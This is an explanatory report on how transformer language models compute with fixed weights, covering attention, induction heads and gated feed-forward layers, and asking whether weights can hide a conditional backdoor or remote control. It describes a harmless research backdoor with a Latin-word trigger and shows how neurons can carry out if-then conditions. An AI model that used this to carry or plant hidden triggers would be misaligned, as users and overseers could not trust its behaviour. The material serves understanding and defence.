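# How a transformer computes with fixed weights, and whether it can hide conditional or remote control

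## What a trained model is, and what "hidden control" could mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a sentence, a question or a page of code, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Software around the model then picks one piece, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Chatbots and coding assistants produce their answers this way.

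Most state-of-the-art general-purpose AI models use an architecture called the transformer (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A transformer is a kind of neural network, which is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training on examples sets the constants in those operations, so a programmer doesn't have to write the model's rules.

The constants are the model's weights. A mid-sized model has about eight billion of them, and the file a user downloads is mostly a list of these numbers. Nobody typed them in, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. So anyone who runs a model that somebody else trained has reason to ask whether the file could hold a behaviour that appears only under a secret condition, and whether someone could steer the model or shut it down remotely.

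### Tokens, vectors and one multiplication

The model computes with numbers, so text must first be converted to numbers. A small program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its position in that list. It tends to keep common words whole and split rarer ones into several tokens. The English–German translation model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used a list of about 37,000 tokens.

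Each token then gets a vector, an ordered list of numbers, from a lookup table that is part of the weights. For example, Gaperon-8B, a research model with eight billion weights and 32 layers, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Nearly all the work after that consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply a vector by it, take each row of the grid in turn, multiply the row's numbers by the matching numbers in the vector, and add up the results. With a grid of two rows and two columns:

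$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ -1 & 3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4\\ 5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\cdot 4+1\cdot 5\\ -1\cdot 4+3\cdot 5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}13\\ 11\end{pmatrix}$$

The four numbers in the grid are weights. The results, 13 and 11, are activations, which the computer calculates from the weights and the current input and discards after use. Changing the input vector to (1, −2) changes the activations to 0 and −7 but leaves the weights unchanged.

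A real model does this on a larger scale. A square matrix that turns one vector of 4,096 numbers into another holds about 16.8 million weights, and a 32-layer model contains a couple of hundred matrices, some smaller and some larger.

### What training changes and what use leaves alone

The weights start as more or less random numbers, and a model with random weights produces gibberish. Training turns the weights into useful ones. The computer runs a stretch of text through the model and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next. It works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It then repeats this step with more text. In 2017 the smaller of two translation models took 100,000 steps, or twelve hours on eight graphics chips. Today, Bengio and colleagues report, the first stage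 of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then change the weights further in shorter rounds of training that shape the model into, for example, a polite assistant.

Engineers save copies of the weights during training. Each copy is called a checkpoint, and the version that a company releases is one of many. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine the output for a given input. It lists pre-trained weights, weights from intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned weights as separate types.

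Inference is the use of the model after training. The computer loads the weights, runs an input through them and returns an output. Ordinary inference doesn't change the weights. When a user corrects a chatbot's mistake, the correction becomes part of the model's next input, but all eight billion weights stay the same.

A checkpoint's weights stay fixed, but a product can switch to a new checkpoint. A company that serves a chatbot over the internet can train the model further and swap in the new weights overnight under the same product name, while someone who keeps a downloaded file on a disconnected computer will have the same weights next year. Much of the worry about remote control depends on which of these two situations a person is in.

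### The transformer in outline

A transformer makes each prediction in a single run called a forward pass. The tokenizer turns the text into token numbers, and the embedding table turns those into vectors, one for each position in the text. The vectors then pass through the layers in order. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a position draw on other positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and normalisation steps keep the numbers within a workable range. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into scores, called logits, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

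The transformer came out of research on machine translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as a replacement for recurrent networks, which process a sentence one position at a time. On a standard English–German test, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. That was more than two points above the best earlier systems, and it needed far less computation to train. The original transformer had two halves. An encoder processed the source sentence, where every position could draw on every other, and a decoder wrote the translation token by token, where each position could draw only on what came before it.

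Most current language models keep the decoder and drop the encoder. These decoder-only models were less popular until OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, according to *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026). *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says that "large language model" has mainly referred to decoder-only models since ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022.

The architecture has changed less since then than the pace of new releases might suggest. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka compares GPT-2 from 2019 with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 and notes how similar their structures still are. But the 93 models in Raschka's *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* include hybrids that combine attention with recurrent or related layers. Raschka also points out that OpenAI has not published complete specifications for its recent GPT models. What holds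 for documented transformers probably holds for closed ones too, but outsiders cannot check it part by part.

### Two senses of "feed-forward"

One term in that outline causes the most confusion because people use it in two senses when they argue about hidden behaviour.

Vaswani and colleagues used the name "feed-forward layer" for the part of each transformer layer that applies the same operation to every position independently of the others. Gaperon-8B has 32 feed-forward layers, alternating with 32 attention parts.

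"Feed-forward" also describes a computation in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. In a transformer, nothing that layer 20 produces returns to layer 5 during the same forward pass. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that in a recurrent network, the state at each word depends on the state at the previous word, so the network has to compute the states one after another. A transformer has no such chain within a layer, so the computer can work out all positions at once from the vectors that enter the layer.

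So attention is part of a feed-forward computation, even though it is not a feed-forward layer. "One-way" is a clearer name for the direction, but it applies only to a single forward pass. A model runs many passes to write a paragraph, and each new token becomes input for the next pass. The argument that a feed-forward network can't keep track of anything may therefore hold for one pass but not for a whole paragraph.

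### Three things people mean by "hidden control"

Backdoors, kill switches and malware are different things found in different places, and a test for one can miss the others. Public debate tends to use the three terms interchangeably.

A model's weights can hide a behaviour that appears only under a certain input condition, called its trigger. If someone planted the behaviour deliberately, it is called a backdoor. Gaperon-8B contains a harmless backdoor whose trigger, chosen by the model's makers, is a sequence of three Latin words (nine tokens). *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model continues an English text in French when the text ends with those words. The model file has the same layers and number of weights as it would have without the backdoor, and only the values of the weights differ.

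The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a stricter definition, under the name "trojan". Its entry, which takes its wording from NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), requires the modification to be malicious and hard to detect. The trigger must also be rare in normal operation, since a common one would soon make users suspicious. The Latin words are rare enough, but they don't meet the condition of malice. Malice makes no difference to the mechanism, so a harmless example is useful for study.

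Remote control means that a party outside the machine changes or stops the model's behaviour after release by sending something to it. This requires a sender and a channel. A backdoor can work without them, because its condition can be a phrase that an innocent user happens to type or a date that happens to appear in a document. Remote control does not require a backdoor either, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for a customer by closing the account. NIST's definition somewhat blurs this distinction, because its trojan acts "upon a signal from an attacker", which combines the stored condition with the sent signal. An attacker may well want both, with a backdoor stored in the weights and a trigger sent later from outside. A defender can stop that attack by blocking either one.

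The third possibility is that control is hidden in the conventional software around the neural network. Weights do nothing until software loads them and carries out the multiplications, so a usable release has to include more than the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer, a full account of its architecture and enough code to run it. Around that code there is usually a harness, the software that feeds the model its input and may carry out the actions it writes, such as sending an e-mail or running a command. Any of this code can open files or contact a distant server if someone wrote it to do so. When Bengio and colleagues define tampering, their example is hidden code in an AI system "that enables unauthorised control". They distinguish an AI system,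 such as ChatGPT, from a model inside it, such as GPT-5. The distinction matters here because a poisoned installer could take over a computer even if the weights were harmless, and an expert who examined only the weights would find nothing wrong.

### Two opposed intuitions

When people first hear how a language model works, they tend to take one of two views, and there is a serious argument for each.

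One side argues that the arithmetic leaves no room for hidden control. The weight file contains no instruction such as "if these three words appear, then switch to French". It contains constants, and the same constants multiply every input, whoever sends it. The argument also has a mathematical version. Multiplication by a fixed matrix is additive, which means that the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. In the small example above, (4, 5) gave (13, 11) and (1, −2) gave (0, −7), so their sum (5, 3) must give (13, 4), and it does. Such a mechanism can't produce a strong effect only when three signals appear together, because each signal contributes the same fixed share when it appears alone. Adding depth doesn't help, because a hundred such multiplications in a row equal a single multiplication by some other matrix. This argument is correct for multiplication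 by fixed matrices, but whether it applies to a transformer depends on whether anything else happens between the first layer and the last.

The other side points to the size of the file. Eight billion numbers, at two bytes each, take up 16 gigabytes, and no person chose any of them. Training found the patterns they encode automatically, in an enormous amount of internet text, much of it written by strangers. Nobody can point to the numbers that hold the capital of Peru, so there is little reason to expect anyone to spot the ones that hold a password. Ordinary use offers little reassurance, because a backdoored model by definition behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent, and a model with a well-made backdoor could also give a million good answers. On this view the file could contain anything, including a passphrase, a date after which the model writes worse code, or an off switch for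 wartime.

"Anything at all" may be too broad, because the eight billion numbers have an effect only through the particular series of operations that uses them. How much those operations could do with the best-chosen numbers depends on the layers, not on whether people can read the numbers.

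## Attention: how each position draws on earlier ones

Attention is the only part of a standard transformer layer that moves information from one position in the text to another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer with no layers, only the embedding table and the final matrix. Without attention, this model predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can learn is how often one token follows another, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

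The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. They all use the same procedure with different weights, so describing one is enough.

### One head, step by step

The head multiplies the running vector at each position by three fixed matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get three much shorter vectors called the query, key and value. The query determines which other positions matter to this one, the key determines which queries this position matches, and the value is the content this position can pass on. The names come from databases, where a query returns the value stored under the one key it matches. In a head, every key matches to some degree, so the result is a blend of values.

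To score a match, the head multiplies each number in the query by the corresponding number in the key and adds the results to get the dot product. The dot product is large when the two vectors point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. The head then divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in the query. Vaswani and colleagues introduced this division because vectors with more entries tend to give larger dot products. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Their model used d = 64, so a typical score before the division would be about 8 in size. They suspected that scores of that size would push softmax into a range where training gets almost no signal about how to improve.

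The causal mask then replaces the score of every later position with minus infinity. During training the model processes whole passages at once, so without the mask a position could copy the token it is supposed to predict.

Softmax then turns the remaining scores into shares by replacing each score $s$ with $e^s$ and dividing by the total. The shares sum to one, and each is positive unless its score is minus infinity, which gives a share of exactly zero. Researchers call the shares "attention weights", but this report uses "shares" because they are activations that change with every input, unlike the model's fixed weights.

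Finally, the head multiplies each position's value by its share and adds the results into one short vector. A fourth fixed matrix, the output projection $W_O$, turns this into a full-length vector, which the model adds to the running vector.

Apart from the mask and the output projection, one formula covers all positions at once:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

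Q, K and V are grids of queries, keys and values, with one row for each position. $K^{\top}$ is K with its rows turned into columns. The product $QK^{\top}$ is therefore a square grid of scores, where the entry in row i and column j measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j. After the mask removes the later positions, softmax works on each row separately. Multiplying by V then produces one weighted sum of values per row.

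### Three tokens, worked through

Take the text "Anna Paul she" and give each token a vector of two numbers. The first number is 1 for female words and −1 for male ones. The second is 1 for names and −1 for pronouns. Training rarely produces numbers that a person can read so easily, but the arithmetic in a real model is the same. The head has these four matrices:

$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad W_K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\quad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad W_O=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

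Multiplying each token's vector by the first three gives:

| Token | Vector | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 1) | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Paul | (−1, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, 2) | (0, −2) |
| she | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | (1, −2) | (0, 2) |

The query of "she" is (2, 1). Its score with "Anna" is 2·1 + 1·2 = 4, its score with "Paul" is 2·(−1) + 1·2 = 0, and its score with itself is 2·1 + 1·(−2) = 0. Dividing by √2 gives 2.83, 0 and 0. Softmax exponentiates these to get 16.92, 1 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 18.92, to get shares of 0.894, 0.053 and 0.053.

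The weighted sum of the values is 0.894·(2, 0) + 0.053·(0, −2) + 0.053·(0, 2) = (1.79, 0). The output projection turns this into (1.79, 1.79), which is 1.79 times Anna's vector. The model adds this to the vector of "she", which gives (2.79, 0.79) at the pronoun's position. Later layers can then use the information about Anna at that position.

The full grid for all three positions shows the work of the mask. The first arrow applies the mask, and the second divides by √2 and applies softmax:

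$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-4&4\\-4&0&0\\4&0&0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}0&-\infty&-\infty\\-4&0&-\infty\\4&0&0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.056&0.944&0\\0.894&0.053&0.053\end{pmatrix}$$

The 4 in the top right corner is the score of "Anna" with "she". Without the mask, the first position would take 94% of its blend from "she", which comes two places later.

If the last token is instead "he", with the vector (−1, −1), and all four matrices stay the same, its query is (−2, 1), its key is (−1, −2) and its value is (−2, 0). The scores are 0 with "Anna", 4 with "Paul" and 0 with "he" itself.

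| Text | Share of "Anna" | Share of "Paul" | Share of the pronoun | Output at the pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Paul she | 0.894 | 0.053 | 0.053 | (1.79, 1.79) |
| Anna Paul he | 0.053 | 0.894 | 0.053 | (−1.79, 1.79) |

The sixteen numbers in the matrices are the same in both rows, but information flows from Anna in one text and from Paul in the other because the inputs differ. A real model uses far more numbers. They too stay the same for every text, while where information flows from depends on the input.

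This already undermines the argument from additivity, which holds only if each part of the input contributes the same amount whatever the other parts are. In the example, "Anna" has the same vector, key and value in both texts, but its share of the blend is seventeen times larger when the last token is "she". Computing a score multiplies one activation by another, and softmax makes every share depend on all the scores in its row, so neither step is multiplication by a fixed matrix.

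Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a model with only attention layers is run twice. All the shares are recorded in the first run and held constant at those values in the second. Leaving normalisation aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. So in a model of this kind, the departure from additive arithmetic comes entirely from computing the shares.

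### Why a layer has several heads

A head produces one blend per position. If a verb's position needs information from both its subject and a word that fixes the tense, a single head has to blend the two, and they may be hard to separate afterward. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as their reason for using several heads. Their model had vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads per layer, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. Because the heads were narrow, all eight together took about as much computation as one head using all 512 numbers.

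Their description joins the eight results end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. As Elhage and colleagues point out, this is the same as giving each head its own slice of that matrix and adding the outputs:

$$W_O\begin{pmatrix}r_1\\ \vdots\\ r_h\end{pmatrix}=W_O^{(1)}r_1+\dots+W_O^{(h)}r_h$$

Here h is the number of heads, $r_i$ is the weighted sum of values from head i, and $W_O^{(i)}$ is the block of columns in $W_O$ that multiplies it. The heads in one layer don't affect one another, and their contributions add up. Researchers can therefore measure how much a single head contributes. Kulumba and colleagues used this decomposition to look for the heads that respond to the Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B.

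A head's query and key matrices determine where it takes information from, while its value and output matrices determine what information it moves. In a model with a single attention layer, this separation means that a head can respond to a pair of tokens but can't limit its effect to one particular combination of three. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At "in" or "at", the head draws on the earlier "keep" and raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". Because "keep" has the same value in both cases, the head also raises the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". They found many such errors in small models of this kind.

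In one of these single-layer models, ten of the twelve heads seemed mainly to copy tokens, judging by a mathematical summary of their matrices. When such a head draws on a token, it makes the same token more likely to come next.

### How position enters the scores

The toy head can't account for word order. For the text "Paul Anna she" it would again give Anna a share of 0.894, and for "Anna Anna she" it would give each "Anna" a share of 0.486.

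Vaswani and colleagues dealt with this by adding a position-dependent vector to each token's vector before the first layer. Many current models use rotary position encoding instead. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of modern transformers. The model rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position and leaves the values unchanged. For example, if each query and key has two numbers and the step is 30 degrees, the model rotates those at position 1 by 30 degrees and those at position 2 by 60 degrees.

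A dot product depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them. If both vectors turn by the same extra amount, it stays the same. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) writes this as

$$(R_m q)^{\top}(R_n k)=q^{\top}R_{n-m}\,k$$

where q is the query at position m, k is the key at position n, and $R_m$ is the matrix that rotates by m steps. Only the difference n − m remains on the right-hand side. A match between positions 9 and 10 therefore scores the same as a match between positions 10,009 and 10,010 with the same queries and keys.

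In the toy example, the query of "she" and the key of "Anna" both have length √5, and the angle between them is about 37 degrees. The rotation changes their score from 4 to 5·cos(37° − 30°·distance). In "Anna Anna she", the nearer name now scores 4.96 and the farther one 4.60, and their shares change from an even split to 0.55 and 0.43. The score peaks at a distance of about 1.2 positions. Different query and key matrices would move the peak, so training can produce heads that nearly always draw on the previous token.

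Real heads use longer vectors and rotate the numbers in pairs, each pair at its own speed. Pair j turns by $\theta_j=b^{-2j/d}$ radians per position, where d is the vector's length, b is a constant such as 10,000, and j counts from 0. In a head with 128 numbers, the fastest pair turns by 57 degrees per position and completes a circle in about six tokens, while the slowest takes about 54,000. A head can use the fast pairs to tell neighbouring positions apart and the slow pairs to tell near positions from far ones.

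The T5 model uses a simpler scheme, adding a trained number to each score according to the distance between the two positions (*Functional Equivalence in Attention*, 2026). In either scheme, the rule is still fixed, and it depends on distance as well as content.

### Induction heads: finding a pattern and continuing it

Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", two heads in successive layers can together raise the logit of "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the last time. Neither head can do this alone. Elhage and colleagues discovered this mechanism in models with two attention layers and named the second head an induction head.

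The first head uses position to draw on the preceding token. At "sat", it copies information about "cat" into the running vector. The copy has to be in a form that later layers can distinguish from the token itself, or "sat, preceded by cat" would look like a mixture of the two words. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes this step as a remapping, in which the head's value and output matrices send the vector for "cat" to a different vector that stands for "preceded by cat".

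In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from these "preceded by" entries. At the second "cat", it computes its query from the current token.

| Position | Token | Entry added by the first head | Matches the query from the second "cat"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | none | no |
| 2 | cat | preceded by "The" | no |
| 3 | sat | preceded by "cat" | yes |
| 4 | on | preceded by "sat" | no |
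| 5 | the | preceded by "on" | no |
| 6 | mat | preceded by "the" | no |
| 7 | . | preceded by "mat" | no |
| 8 | The | preceded by "." | no |
| 9 | cat | preceded by "The" | no |

If the match scores 6 after scaling and the other eight positions score 0, softmax gives "sat" 98% of the attention weight. The value and output matrices then pass on the identity of that token, which raises the logit of "sat". If the model writes "sat", the same two heads will raise the logit of "on" at the next step.

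One layer isn't enough for this. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), the vectors for "sat" and the second "cat" initially have no information in common, so no query could match them. An earlier head has to create the connection. This is called K-composition because the output of one head goes into the keys of another. An earlier head can also feed a later head's queries or values, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls Q-composition and V-composition.

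The pair of heads works like a small program that checks whether the current token has occurred before and, if it has, makes the token that followed it more likely. The condition doesn't depend on any particular word. Elhage and colleagues tested their two-layer model on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about language are useless, and the heads still found the repetitions. When there was no earlier occurrence, the heads attended to a special marker at the start of the text and contributed almost nothing. So these weights store a general procedure that operates on whatever words are in the context.

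Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar rather than identical tokens, account for most of a transformer's ability to improve its predictions as the context grows. They followed 34 models through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared during a short early phase of training, when the model also became much better at using context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match.

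Olsson and colleagues consider their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, because removing the heads removed much of the models' ability to learn from context. For large models, their evidence is mainly correlational, and they acknowledge that something else that develops during the same phase of training could be responsible. The mechanism itself is better supported than the claim that it explains most learning from context.

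Induction heads also show why a table of shares can mislead an inspector. At the second "cat", the table for the induction head shows a large share for "sat". It doesn't show that the match depends on information another head wrote at "sat" in an earlier layer.

### What current models change

The computation needed for full attention grows quickly with the length of the text. With 100,000 tokens, each head has about five billion pairs of positions to score, and the computer has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory while it generates. Developers have therefore changed the design in several ways. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 59 publicly documented releases up to September 2026. Of the 27 releases from 2026, 17 combine different kinds of attention or memory in one model, while none of the six from 2022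 and 2023 did. The catalogue covers only a selection of releases and can't include designs that companies keep secret.

Grouped-query attention, the mildest change, has several heads share one set of keys and values while each keeps its own queries. According to *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 36 layers has 32 query heads and eight key-value heads per layer, so four query heads share each set. Every head still computes its own attention shares from the input. Among the eleven strong open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compared, K2-Horizon uses this design in full.

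Latent attention instead compresses the keys and values, storing one short vector per token rather than separate keys and values for every head. Fixed matrices relate this vector to what each head uses. Kimi K3 uses a version of this. Compression may lose some detail, but the input still determines the route in the same way.

Sliding-window attention narrows the mask so that a position can draw only on a limited number of recent tokens. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 60 sliding-window layers and ten global layers that cover the whole context. In a sliding-window layer, a token outside the window always gets a share of zero, whatever its content, but the shares within the window still depend on the input. Information from a distant phrase can reach the current position through a global layer, or over several sliding-window layers, each of which can carry it one window further.

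In sparse attention, a head scores only a subset of the earlier tokens. Some designs fix the subset by position, and others first select promising tokens with a calculation that takes less compute. MiniMax-M3 uses sparse attention in 57 layers and ordinary attention in three. When the selection depends on content, the input affects both which tokens are selected and the share each one receives.

Linear attention makes the largest change, replacing the list of separate keys and values with a fixed-size memory matrix that it updates at every token. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a two-part update in Kimi Delta Attention, the version used in most of Kimi K3's layers. The layer first fades the matrix's old contents, at rates that it computes from the input and that differ between parts of the matrix. It then computes what the faded memory would return for the current key and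 writes in a correction based on the difference between that result and the current value.

This matrix is an activation, though it can be mistaken for weights because it changes as the model reads. The trained weights, which determine how fast the memory fades and what is written to it, stay constant, so the rule is as fixed as in any other head. The difference from other heads is that a later position can't draw directly on a single earlier token, because the memory has already merged that token with the others. The input has its main influence earlier, when the layer computes what to keep.

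Perhaps for this reason, developers haven't relied on linear attention alone. Kimi K3 follows every three linear-attention layers with one latent-attention layer, and Qwen3.8-27B uses a similar three-to-one pattern. All eleven models that Tan and colleagues compared still have layers in which a position can draw directly on particular earlier tokens.

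## Feed-forward layers: how fixed weights carry out an if-then

After attention brings information from other positions to the current one, the feed-forward layer processes the result. Most of a model's weights are in these layers. In Llama 3's 8-billion-weight model, they contain about 5.6 billion weights, or 70% of the total, calculated from the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That model has the same number of layers and the same vector length as Gaperon-8B.

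The argument from additivity holds only for fixed multiplications, so it doesn't apply to attention, which multiplies activations with each other. It doesn't apply to the original feed-forward layer either, for a simpler reason. That layer has one extra operation between two fixed multiplications.

### Two matrices with a cut-off between them

Vaswani and colleagues defined the layer as

$$\text{FFN}(x)=W_2\,\max(0,\;W_1x+b_1)+b_2$$

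Here x is the vector at one position, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are fixed matrices, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are fixed lists of numbers called biases. In their model x had 512 numbers, which $W_1$ turned into 2,048 and $W_2$ turned back into 512. The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each layer has its own matrices and biases.

Without the cut-off, the layer would be a single multiplication by $W_2W_1$, plus a constant, and the additivity argument would apply in full.

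Each of the 2,048 numbers in the middle belongs to one neuron. Neuron i owns a row of $W_1$, written $k_i$, one bias $b_i$, and a column of $W_2$, written $v_i$. The layer's output is then a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=b_2+\sum_i \max(0,\;k_i\cdot x+b_i)\,v_i$$

The dot product $k_i\cdot x$ measures how well the input matches the neuron's pattern, and a negative bias sets the threshold for a match. The pattern, the bias and the vector $v_i$ are all constants, and together they implement an if-then. If the dot product exceeds the threshold, the neuron adds $v_i$ multiplied by the excess. Otherwise, it adds nothing.

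### One neuron, four inputs

Suppose that one number in the vector is 1 when the current word is "bank" and 0 otherwise, and that another is 1 when the earlier text mentions a river. The second number can be there only because an attention head put it there, since the feed-forward layer can't read other positions. A neuron with weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 1.5, meaning a bias of −1.5, gives these outputs:

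| "bank" | river | Sum minus 1.5 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the neuron's output vector is (4, −2), the layer adds (2, −1) in the last case and nothing in the other three. This addition could make "erosion" more likely as a later word and "loan" less likely.

An additive mechanism could not produce this table. The same method works for three features: with weights (1, 1, 1) and a threshold of 2.5, the output is 0.5 when all three are present and 0 when any is missing. One neuron can therefore respond to three words together, provided that attention has gathered the three signals at one position.

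Other weights give other conditions. A neuron with weights (1, −1) and a threshold of 0.5 fires when the first feature is present and the second is absent. The layer adds up its neurons' outputs, so neurons can also be combined. A neuron with weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 0.5 outputs 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the four rows of the table. Subtracting three times the output of the "bank" neuron leaves 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is positive only when exactly one of the two features is present.

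### A smooth threshold leaks a little

Many current models replace ReLU with a smooth function called SiLU or Swish:

$$\text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For large positive z it is almost equal to z, and for large negative z it is almost zero. In between it dips slightly below zero. The same neuron with SiLU no longer switches off completely, and how much it leaks depends on the size of its weights:

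| "bank" | river | Weights (1, 1), threshold 1.5 | Weights (10, 10), threshold 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.274 | −0.000005 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.189 | −0.033 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.189 | −0.033 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.311 | 4.967 |

With small weights the neuron is a poor switch, because its output for one feature is more than half the size of its output for both. Multiplying the weights and the threshold by ten gives SiLU inputs of −5 and 5, which makes the output for both features about 150 times the size of the output for one. Training can therefore make a condition as sharp as needed. But a smooth neuron's output is almost never exactly zero, so the neuron is "on" only to a degree.

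### The gated layer

The layer now in common use is called SwiGLU. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed it along with several relatives. It has three matrices, which *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) labels gate, up and down:

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means that the computer multiplies the two lists entry by entry. As a sum over neurons, with $g_i$ and $u_i$ for the rows of the gate and up matrices and $d_i$ for the columns of the down matrix, this is

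$$\text{SwiGLU}(x)=\sum_i \text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)\,d_i$$

Each neuron now measures the input in two ways and multiplies the results. When the gate's match is strongly negative, the product is close to zero unless the second match is extremely large. When the gate is open, the second match sets the size and direction of the effect. If it is negative, the layer subtracts $d_i$ instead of adding it.

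Shazeer compared eight versions of the feed-forward layer in a 12-layer encoder-decoder model. The gated versions have three weight matrices instead of two, so he cut their neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the total number of weights equal. After 524,288 training steps, the prediction error on unseen text (log-perplexity, where lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. The gap is small but probably real, since it was 0.053 in shorter runs that he repeated four times, and repeated runs of the same design varied by only 0.005 to 0.010.

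He also tested a version that multiplied the two matches without applying ReLU or SiLU. It reached 1.648, beating the ReLU layer. This bears directly on the additivity argument because it shows that multiplying two readings of the input is enough to make a layer useful, even without a cut-off.

Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement and credited "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU has since become standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, but the theoretical reasons for its success are still poorly understood.

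### Thresholds without bias terms

The "bank" neuron depended on its bias of −1.5, but many current models have no biases in these layers. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) reproduces the configuration of Llama-3.1-8B, which has them switched off. Without a bias, a ReLU neuron can't fire for two features together while staying at zero for each one alone. If its weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, its input is $w_1$ when only the first feature is present, $w_2$ when only the second is, and $w_1+w_2$ when both are. For the neuron to stay at zero in the first two cases, neither weight can be positive, so their sum can't be positive either.

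The restriction disappears if the vector contains a number that is the same for every input. With the input $(x_1, x_2, 1)$ and the weights (1, 1, −1.5), the neuron computes exactly what the "bank" neuron computed. Training can create such a constant by giving all token vectors a common component. Llama's normalisation step rescales the vector before it reaches the layer. This affects how strongly the neuron fires but not whether it fires, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign.

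Encoding an absent feature as −1 instead of 0 also works. A neuron with weights (1, 1) and no bias then receives 2 when both features are present, 0 when only one is, and −2 when neither is. After ReLU, the output is 2 in the first case and 0 in the other two.

A gated neuron can compute the "and" without either trick, because it multiplies two values. Suppose its gate vector has weight 1 on the first feature only, and its other vector has weight 1 on the second feature only. If each feature is 0 or 1, the product is SiLU(1)·1 = 0.73 when both are present and exactly 0 in the other three cases.

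Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the directions of each gated neuron's three vectors in 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, whose results they consider representative, the gate and up vectors of most neurons are nearly perpendicular, so the neuron measures two different things. Random vectors with thousands of entries would also be nearly perpendicular, so this alone doesn't prove that training made use of the second condition. In roughly a fifth of that model's neurons, the output vector points in much the same direction as the up vector while the gate measures something else. That alignment is harder to attribute to chance, and it means the neuron strengthens a concept that is already present, on condition that another one is present too. The paper's example is a neuron that reinforces "review" as the next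 word only when a verb is expected.

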